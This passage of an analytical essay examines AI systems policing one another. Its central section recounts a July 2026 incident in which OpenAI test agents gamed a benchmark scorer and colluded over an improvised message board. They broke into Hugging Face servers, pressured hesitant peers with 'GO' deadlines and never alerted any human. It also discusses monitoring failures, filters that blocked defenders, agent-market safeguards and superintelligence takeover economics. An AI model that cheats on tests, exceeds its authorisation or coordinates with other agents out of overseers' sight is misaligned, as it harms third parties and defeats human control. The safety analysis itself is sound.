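Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models that differed more shared fewer errors. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. When pairs were instead ranked by differences in meaning, which most earlier studies had measured, the ranking predicted almost nothing, with scores of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different. So it seems possible to roughly halve the overlap in errors by choosing models well. In Kohli's formula, lowering the average correlation among twenty judges from 0.39 to 0.2 would make them equivalent to 4.2 independent judges instead of 2.4. However, Tieman and Markou measured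 existing pairs of models and did not build a panel to test whether it worked better.

Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In the simulated job market, employers as a group hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different company, even though these models were more alike than randomly selected ones. Several varied but weak checkers may do worse than one strong checker, so developers would have to look for models that are both good and different, and these qualities tend to conflict.

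Rewarding models for being different may not be enough either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer (2026) in which players of a game sometimes earned more by choosing differently from one another. In those cases, human players made different choices, but language models still chose alike. For now, the more promising ways to get variety are to train models on different data or to keep some human checkers, whose errors overlapped much less in Kohli's comparison.

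## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Pricing experiments, simulated vending machines and leaderboards are only indirect evidence of whether AI systems would stop one another from doing serious harm. A real case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but hundreds worked together, and investigators found none that alerted a human. Hugging Face then used AI to help uncover the attack.

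METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI risk, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. The other first-hand accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarizes a longer technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

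### What the agents wanted

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each task gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent must exploit the weakness to get a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it succeeded. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for many days.

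Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from this group. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one task noticed that other agents were using the same internal service and left a request for help where they could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

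In less than four hours, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. They could have submitted the flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check this, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

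The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of earlier attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Most had more than one reason.

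In a passage quoted by Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded from its own records that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. It said the agent had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. METR thinks understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers, but it found the two motives hard to separate.

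### How many joined and how many refused

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. After another confirmed that it worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

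Many of the agents recognized that they had no permission for this in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the scope of its task but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as reasons to continue.

METR describes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI quotes two that "walked away", one of which called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Neither organization says how many refused. More than nine-tenths of the 533 agents joined, and some of the rest may have been busy with something else.

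Agents occasionally restrained one another. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed, although it was working from a computer that the agents had already hacked. OpenAI also writes that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. This is the closest the incident came to one AI system stopping another, but OpenAI doesn't say how often it happened or whether it worked.

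Pressure from other agents could also overcome an agent's restraint. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its task covered only the test software. A second agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission, wrote "GO authorization arrived!", and went ahead, though no human had authorized it.

METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' work for cases where an agent considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of those agents did so. According to the AI model that helped with the analysis, some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote after finding evidence of the breach. Some instead posted warnings on the message board, which only other agents read.

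OpenAI had apparently given the agents no obvious way to report misconduct. That explains only part of this silence, because agents that had just found their way onto the internet did not look for a way to contact someone. Brin's proposal to reward AI systems for denouncing one another depends on them thinking to do so. Hardly any of these agents did, though many had noticed that something was wrong.

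### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the agents' experiments required a volunteer to wreck its own task. For example, an agent might have to crash the software it was supposed to attack to find out whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. An agent that coordinated much of the work appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

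One agent had promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of agents, and added "please honor commit". The reluctant agent noted that something told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that going ahead was fairer. METR thinks it probably ran the experiment. Another agent with a very large budget left agreed after others urged it on, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

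These sacrifices were smaller than they might seem. Many of the volunteers had already seen the flag for their task illegitimately, and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Agents that still had a chance were sometimes more careful. The agent that had invented one type of experiment deleted its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the experiment was more likely to spoil its result than to produce anything useful.

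Even so, the agents shared discoveries freely, and METR did not notice any that took advantage of the others' work without contributing. The agents rarely traded help explicitly or needed to, whereas Yudkowsky's designer had to bribe the inspector.

Training is a likely reason. According to OpenAI, it had trained the main model involved to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents through an official tool. During training, agents without that tool occasionally found their own ways to communicate, and the training reinforced this. The more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common over one training run.

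Christiano's reason for expecting training to discourage collusion holds only if unwanted cooperation lowers the score. In these runs, cooperation could raise the score, because an agent that got help from another was more likely to complete its task.

### Whether this was a test of Drexler's proposal

The agents met nearly all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. About 95 percent ran on the same unreleased research model, and the other 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Their tasks were similar, and some were identical. Any agent could write to any other, and they worked together for days in full view of the group. METR found that the agents often understood very terse messages at once, and suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models.

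Large numbers did not help either, because a few dozen agents could have attacked Hugging Face without the rest. An agent that refused barely weakened the attack. It would have had to tell somebody outside the group to make a difference.

More importantly, the agents were not rivals. OpenAI scored each one on its own task, so none lost anything when another succeeded, and no agent was rewarded for exposing another. This is equivalent to setting the reward for reporting to zero in the game with twenty systems, where it is then never in a system's interest to report. The incident shows that similar agents can cooperate spontaneously, even when their developer tries to keep them apart. It provides little evidence about how different models would behave if their developer gave them opposed goals, as Drexler recommends.

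The incident does cast doubt on one of Drexler's safeguards, which is to let agents communicate only through a few limited channels. OpenAI had intended these agents not to communicate at all. After an outage in early July, it rebuilt the internal service they had been misusing, which happened to erase an earlier message board. When the tests resumed, the agents had a new board within about a day. Drexler expects developers to limit connections for ordinary engineering reasons, but they also have practical reasons to let many agents share one service, and here a shared service was enough for the agents to communicate.

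Later agents also benefited from earlier ones without being in contact with them. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. Restricting messages between agents would therefore have to include removing anything one agent leaves where another can find it.

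The agents also invented ways to work together more reliably. They adopted words for claiming a job, pausing the others and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began attaching cryptographic signatures to their messages, so that readers could check that two messages came from the same agent. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures. Brin wanted registered identities so that AI systems could hold one another to account, but here the agents used something similar to coordinate a break-in.

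Their cooperation was far from perfect, though. Some agents ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work, and one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. This suggests that AI systems can cooperate effectively well before they can do so reliably. These failures do not contradict Yudkowsky, who was talking about much more capable systems.

### How Hugging Face detected and investigated the attack

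Hugging Face's security software uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise. According to Hugging Face, this system was the first to detect the break-in, by connecting several warning signs. The company's staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also called in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

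To find out what had happened, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. It first tried leading commercial models, which run on their developers' computers. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. It finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Using its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

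LeCun's prediction that good AI would defeat bad AI fits the break-in fairly well. The good AI detected the attack and helped explain it, but people chose the response and carried it out.

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July, and the company did not shut them out until Monday 13 July. Hugging Face later changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had caused some of the delay. Most of the attack was over by the time the company acted. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but doubts that they had run out of budget. Had they kept running, Hugging Face would probably have faced many more attackers on Monday.

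The commercial models' refusals are a problem for anyone who hopes AI systems will police one another. Developers train and filter their models to refuse hacking, and these safeguards stopped the defenders while the attackers ran with some of theirs switched off. METR had the same difficulty when it began its investigation, until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an attack. It did not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

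Hugging Face's choice also had an advantage that the company did not mention. Models from different developers share slightly fewer errors, so a Chinese model may have been more likely to catch things that an OpenAI model would miss. OpenAI and Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the log, but they did so on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials.

METR's investigation shows the difficulty of using similar models as checks. The agents' records were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second copy to review the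 case, and that copy suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the code. METR noticed no outright lies, but could not rule them out.

### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

OpenAI had AI models that could have caught its agents by reading their written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors for its review with the benefit of hindsight.

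Simpler monitoring did raise an alarm, but people did not act on it. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the internal service as a message board, but the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. An internal team had also seen message board activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after the June alert, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

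An AI critic that reports misconduct therefore needs to report to someone who understands the message and has the authority to act. OpenAI says it has since introduced automated alerts, and it expects staff to pause the activity that triggered the most severe ones unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working towards systems that shut down dangerous runs without waiting for a person. Those would be closer to the checks that Brin and LeCun have in mind, though the developer would own both the checker and the system being checked.

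### How much the investigators could see

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records it saw were from 7 July or later. METR's scope excluded the agents' first message boards in May and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behavior arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

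The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It also admits that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by concern that other companies might stop inviting outsiders if a report was too harsh.

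METR's access improved over time. OpenAI first supplied about 80 records that it had chosen itself, and later about 285. When METR questioned whether these were complete, OpenAI checked and found that they covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 records selected by a simple search. To test these, METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that it now had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

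METR's figures for the number of agents and messages therefore seem solid. Its claims about motives are less certain because they rest largely on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the records. That reading might be too kind to the agents, in which case METR is more likely to have understated their deception than exaggerated it. The claim that no agent alerted a human falls between these in certainty. A search by an AI model can miss things, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has mentioned receiving a warning from an agent.

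### Whether it was a step towards loss of control

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it shows that today's models could cause incidents in which people lose control of AI. Its technical report is more reassuring and attributes the behavior to an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In OpenAI's later tests, models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task when run with the instructions and software its customers use.

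At the end of July, before the detailed reports appeared, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have regarded what they did as cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. METR's evidence contradicts the idea that the agents did not know they were breaking the rules, since many acknowledged it in their written reasoning. But it supports Carreira's view that they did not set out to do damage. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to automatic scorers and security filters. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, one decided to wait until the service recovered and another told the group that its access had ended.

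The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the reports suggests that they meant to take power or escape from OpenAI for good. Yet some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Yudkowsky and others have long expected AI systems to seek resources in this way, whatever their goals. OpenAI also arguably did not control its agents between 8 and 19 July, because it did not know what they were doing.

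The word "outlier" also does not seem to fit all of the behavior. The full combination of circumstances may have been unusual, but OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. METR adds that agents from other companies have done the same in other incidents.

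## Google DeepMind's proposal for a market of AI agents with safeguards built in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face pooled their discoveries without being asked. Seven months earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had suggested that networks of agents might one day gain far broader abilities in a similar way. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

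Google DeepMind's example is a financial report. One agent takes the job and divides it up. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth writes code to look for trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone. Agents could hire one another for such work in a market, and businesses have a reason to let them, because a cheap specialist is often good enough.

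A network like this might coordinate better than a company. Agents exchange information quickly, many can be copies of one model, and a single coordinator can deal with all of them without middle managers. A better coordinating program could suddenly make the network more capable. There might be no clear moment when the network became generally intelligent, and no developer would have tested it as a whole.

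If this is right, many agents trading with one another could create a dangerous system, which is a problem for the argument that they would keep such a system in check.

Tomašev and colleagues supported the hypothesis partly by noting that most single models could not yet reliably do software tasks that take a person three hours. In 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours about half the time. The faster single models improve, the more likely it is that one of them will become generally capable before any network does. The proposed safeguards would still be useful in that case, because such models would also trade with one another.

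### Four layers of protection

A few months earlier, in *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had asked whether people would design the market for agents or let it grow by itself, and how far events inside it would affect the human economy. They expected it to grow by itself and to be wide open to the human economy. That worried them because of the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs seem to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. No company can close off the market alone, because how open it is depends on what everybody does.

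Google DeepMind's researchers want people to build a "sandbox", a market with controlled connections to the outside world. A later paper proposes four layers of protection for it.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market design | Make harmful conduct difficult or expensive | Insulation, registered identities, reputation, fees, automatic halts |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Resistance to manipulation, a working off switch |
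| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that the rules did not prevent | Live tracking, simulated attacks, trained human overseers |
| Regulation | Connect the market to outside authority | Liability, insurance, taxes on excessive computing power, international agreements |

Most of the new ideas are in market design. Insulation means that agents could get outside data only through approved connections, and a person would check payments, messages and code before they affected the real world. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a "leakage problem". The market is valuable only if it can affect the real world, and every connection that allows this is also a possible leak. A very busy market could also overwhelm the people doing the checking, and agents could manipulate them.

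The limits on accumulation are meant to keep rivals comparable in power. If an agent used too much computing power, created new agents too quickly or suddenly did much better on tests, the market would automatically isolate it and restrict its resources. Governments could also tax excessive accumulation.

Such limits are hard to apply to a group. Suppose no agent may use more than 5 percent of the market's computing power (an invented figure). Seven hundred cooperating agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, could use 70 percent of it while each used only 0.1 percent. Overseers would therefore have to work out from messages and payments which agents were acting together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. But a well-run supply chain would look much the same, and the market is meant to let agents combine their skills.

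### A fee for duplicates

Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents a fee to add text to a shared database, based on how closely the text resembles what the database already holds. If one agent fills the database with redundant text, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. An agent whose text is 95 percent redundant would pay a lot, and one with new, verifiable information would pay little.

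In an example with invented numbers, adding a batch of notes costs an agent $1 and earns it $3, perhaps because its owner pays by the note. A batch of nothing but duplicates costs 100 other agents 5 cents each, or $5 in total, and the harm from other batches is proportional to their share of duplicates. The fee for each batch equals the harm it does.

| Batch | Agent's gain before the fee | Harm to others, and fee | Agent's gain after the fee |
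| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 percent duplicates | $2.00 | $4.75 | −$2.75 |
| 10 percent duplicates | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

The fee leads the agent to add only the second batch, the only one whose benefit exceeds its harm, instead of both.

The fee works only if the measure of duplication is accurate. If the agent could spend 40 cents rewording its duplicates so that they scored 30 percent instead of 95, the fee would fall to $1.50. The agent would then make 10 cents by adding them, and the others would still lose $4.75. The fee could also penalize useful repetition. An agent that independently confirms a doubtful fact adds almost nothing new, but it gives others more reason to believe the fact. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and that the value of information would have to be estimated separately for each kind of problem.

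Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested similar fees in a simulated market. Most agents followed fixed scripts, some honest and some not. When they raised the share of a deal's expected harm that each party had to pay for, from none to all, the agents' total payoff fell from 262 to −67. The average estimated chance that a completed deal was harmful stayed at 31.5 percent.

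Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that charging for the full harm makes the market unsustainable. But their formulas charge both parties to a deal, so at the highest setting the agents pay for the same harm twice. When each party pays half, the harm is paid for once and the total payoff is 97. The starting payoff of 262 leaves out the harm to outsiders. The experiment mainly shows that a fee doesn't help if agents can't respond to it. In a companion simulation where the standard for accepting a deal could adjust, the measure of harm fell by 34 percent and payoffs recovered strongly.

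A flat tax on every deal did worse. Raising it from zero to 30 percent cut the total payoff from 136 to 72, while the estimated chance of harm rose from 29.4 to 31.3 percent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes of this kind to discourage agents from flooding the market with messages, but warn of downsides.

Freezing harmful agents at the best threshold lowered the chance of harm from 32.7 to 30.0 percent, but it also reduced the total payoff by about a quarter. An even stricter threshold made both harm and payoff worse. Random audits made almost no difference.

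The headline result, that strict rules cut welfare by 40 percent without improving safety, is less useful because the market with strict rules also had more dishonest agents and different payoffs than the one without rules. The chance of harm was the same in both markets, despite the market with strict rules having more dishonest agents, so the rules may well have helped.

### Whether safer agents would find customers

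Safety checks cost money and take time. If customers can't tell careful agents from careless ones, they will choose the cheaper agents, and the careful agents will lose business. Economists call this adverse selection. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful agent charges $1.20 per job and fails 1 percent of the time, while a careless one charges $1.00 and fails 5 percent of the time. Each failure costs the customer $10. Including failures, the careful agent costs $1.30 per job on average and the careless one $1.50. A customer who sees only prices picks the careless agent, but one who trusts the certificate would pay the careful agent up to $1.40, which more than covers its extra cost.

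But if the failures harm somebody else, the customer has no reason to pay more, and the agent gains nothing from the certificate. The worst harms from misaligned AI would mostly fall on outsiders. To prevent them, the market's rules would have to require certificates or make owners liable, and the proposal includes both.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied how agents choose sellers by simulating a market in which agents for 100 customers bought from agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. They did not test certificates, fees or reputation. When each customer's agent received the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible outcome. Those models did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by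 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to reason very little and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third offer. An agent that runs safety checks before it answers would often reply too late for its certificate to affect the choice.

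Some of the simulated businesses advertised fake honors, such as a mention in the Michelin restaurant guide. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored these claims, but small models such as gpt-oss-20b paid these businesses more often. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at comparing offers.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) describes certificates that are harder to fake because the issuer signs them cryptographically. The buyer's agent checks the signature before paying. The signature proves who issued the certificate, but not that the issuer tested anything.

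### Whether a reputation keeps sellers honest

Telling AI sellers to be honest may not be enough when they compete. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told language models to write truthful product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models still invented features, such as "organic", at rates of 63 to 80 percent.

The simulated platform could not check these claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that depends on the share of buyers who complain, D, and the seller's current reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1:

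penalty = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075), or zero if D is below 0.075

The number c sets the overall severity of the penalty. An honest seller that gets only a few mistaken complaints loses nothing. If 17.5 percent of buyers complain, a seller with no reputation loses 0.10c and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c. The penalty is heavier for trusted sellers because buyers check their claims less closely, so each complaint probably indicates more false claims. The figure of 3.6 depends on how quickly buyers' attention falls as a seller's reputation rises, a rate the researchers assumed and did not measure.

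All the models the researchers tested made fewer false claims when lying reduced their sales than when it carried no penalty. However, this depended on a short note that the researchers' software gave a seller after its rating fell, suggesting that it reconsider its behavior. Explaining the rating system in the instructions did not by itself lead the models to correct themselves in the same way. A real platform could send such a note, but the seller's owner could tell the agent to ignore it.

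Reputation seems to work less well when buyers can't judge what they need, as with car repairs. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), seller agents without instructions to care about others tried to cheat, and repeated dealings did not make them more honest. Buyer agents looked for low prices and ignored the sellers' incentives. Reputation had mixed effects, and such remedies worked less reliably than in experiments with people. Instructions to care about fairness or the total benefit removed almost all the dishonesty, so the agents' goals mattered more than the market's rules in that setting.

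Tomašev and colleagues would also require a deposit for important jobs, which an agent would lose if an independent AI overseer found it malicious or negligent. Suppose an agent could steal $1,000 and its reputation is worth $600 in future profit. It would gain by stealing unless it also stood to lose a $500 deposit. If it could return under a new name, its reputation would be worth only the cost of building another one, so the deposit would have to be larger. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of this problem, shows that deposits can also raise costs for honest agents. That is a good reason to tie each agent's identity to a legal owner, as the DeepMind proposal does, so that smaller deposits are enough. But a deposit of this size would not deter a system that expected to be out of everyone's reach after a single crime.

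Reputation also depends on accurate reports. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that language models that summarize feedback may give too much weight to praise, so platforms would have to reward criticism.

### Who enforces the rules, and whether the layers fail together

Tomašev and colleagues say that the four layers give enough protection if their failures are largely uncorrelated. But layers that fail for the same reason add little protection, as with AI checkers that share a blind spot.

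Some of the proposal's safeguards could probably fail for the same reason. Reputation, permissions, deposits and legal liability all depend on knowing which agent did what, and the monitors rely on the market's records. A forged identity or an altered record could therefore weaken all of these safeguards at once. The AI overseers, the AI judges that decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, and the agents may also run on similar models and make the same errors. In an episode at OpenAI in July 2026, the separation between agents, the monitoring and the staff's response to warnings all failed.

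Agents can also adapt to the rules. Aiersilan and Savitt scripted some agents to stay just below the level of harm at which the market would freeze them. Markets with these agents had the highest total payoff but the highest chance of harm of the seven they compared. Tomašev and colleagues expect such behavior and want overseers to keep the triggers for intervention secret and to change them.

*Institutional AI* (2026), another framework for governing networks of agents, puts the rules in a public document that is separate from the agents and open to inspection by regulators. A separate program records violations and applies the penalties. A 2026 companion paper with the same main title tested this on competing producers. This is the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside penalties reduced collusion but a ban in the agents' instructions did not. It is some of the best evidence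 that market rules can restrain AI systems, though the market had only two sellers.

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a system in which AI overseers flag problems, automated adjudicators can freeze accounts, and human experts handle the hardest cases. Whoever controls such a system could exclude any agent from the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, might seize control of it. They say that those who run the market must remain accountable, but they don't explain how to ensure this.

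A stock exchange can stop trading on its own market, but agents would trade across many platforms. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the companies running those platforms have no common forum for responding to an incident and no legal protection if they act together. A platform that charges fees and requires deposits could also lose business to one that does not, much as a careful AI developer can fall behind a careless one, so governments would probably have to make the rules compulsory. Many of the measures don't exist yet, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as agents that manage the electricity supply of a university campus.

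### What Hayek might have accepted

Hayek accepted rules for markets, although supporters of free markets may suspect that so many controls amount to central planning. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he distinguished general rules, which people know in advance and can plan around, from commands, by which an authority decides what particular people should do or receive. He compared rules to putting up signposts, and commands to ordering people to take a particular road. He thought competition could survive a ban on poisonous substances or a limit on working hours, and he acknowledged that prices alone do not deal with factory smoke.

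By this standard, the proposed mechanisms differ a good deal.

| Mechanism | Rule or command |
| --- | --- |
| Registered identities, liability and deposits | Rules, if they are the same for everyone |
| Voluntary safety certificates | Rules, because buyers decide what a certificate is worth |
| Fees for harm | Rules, if the market publishes how it calculates them |
| Limits on accumulation | A rule if one limit applies to all, a command if an overseer picks out one agent |
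| Human approval of each outside action | A command, because a person decides case by case |
| Equal starting budgets | A rule about where agents start, not where they finish |
| Markets directed at a chosen mission | Closest to a commanded outcome |

Fees fit Hayek's idea of a rule, but his argument about knowledge is an objection to them. To set the fees, the market's operator would have to know how much harm each duplicate does to every other user, which is information that those users hold. The operator could start with a rough fee and adjust it, but until the fee was right, agents would be responding to the wrong price.

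Secret triggers are harder to reconcile with his view, because an agent can't plan around a rule it doesn't know. They would be less objectionable if the offenses were public and only the inspections were secret. A tax office, for example, publishes the tax law without saying whose accounts it will inspect.

The last two mechanisms come from *Virtual Agent Economies*. Each user's agent would receive the same amount of a special currency and use it to bid for resources such as computing power and data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Hayek would presumably have liked letting bids determine who gets what, but he would have objected if an authority then corrected the results. The authority might feel pressure to do so because more capable agents would bid more cleverly with the same budget.

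The other idea is a "mission economy", a market directed at a goal such as fighting climate change. Tomašev and colleagues repeat criticisms of such missions, including that governments tend to pick winners and that one mission can harm another. They want the market to reward results without favoring particular methods. Agents and their owners could then decide how to cut emissions, for example, but somebody would still choose the goal and the size of the reward. Hayek accepted that governments could pay for services that markets fail to supply, so he might have tolerated a mission whose sponsor was one buyer among many. He would have had much less sympathy for a whole economy organized around one mission.

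Hayek objected to commands partly because they take away people's freedom to make their own plans. This objection applies to the owners of AI agents, but not obviously to the agents. He might therefore have minded a quota on an agent that was gathering too much power less than the same quota on a person, especially since he regarded monopoly as a step towards central planning.

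## Whether rival AI systems would have reason to spare humans

If a market with such safeguards works and no AI system in it can overpower the others, each system has a reason to defend itself against its rivals, but not necessarily to defend people. Humans could expect decent treatment only if the systems cared about them or had something to gain from them.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that even a completely selfish system would usually have something to gain from sparing humans. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. He asks when it would still take less than everything.

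### Three reasons for a selfish superintelligence to hold back

Thompson starts with a superintelligence that governments can still punish, for instance by limiting its electricity. It buys zinc rather than stealing it if the punishment would be worse than paying, and if people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. He then assumes that governments have become too weak to punish it, and looks for other restraints.

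One reason rival AI systems might spare humans is competition between rulers. Suppose several superintelligences each dominate a territory and cannot take anything from one another. People whose ruler robs them can move some of their production to a neighboring territory, where the ruler takes less.

In an example with invented numbers, the people of one territory produce zinc worth 100 a year. Their ruler can seize all of it this year, after which many people leave and it collects only 20 a year. Or it can take 40 every year, which is little enough that people stay. The condition for a lasting cartel applies here too, with plunder in place of undercutting, so the ruler does at least as well by holding back if its discount factor, d, is high enough:

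d ≥ (100 − 40) / (100 − 20) = 0.75

At a d of 0.9, restraint is worth 400 and plunder 280. At 0.5, restraint is worth 80 and plunder 120.

The resemblance to a cartel is awkward for Thompson's argument, because a ruler patient enough to spare its subjects may also be patient enough to keep an agreement with its neighbors to turn away refugees. Thompson accepts that people would have nowhere to go if the superintelligences colluded, as Yudkowsky expects them to.

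Thompson's second restraint does not depend on rivals. He takes it from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits. A ruler that nobody can escape has, in effect, a claim on part of everything its subjects will ever produce. If it seizes everything now, they have no reason to produce much next year, so a patient ruler taxes them instead. The same condition applies as before. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. It might also commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more.

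Thompson concedes that this could amount to slavery. The owner would provide food, health care and education if doing so increased what it could extract, and would avoid cruelty that reduced output. But it would also have reason to use cruelty that made people work harder.

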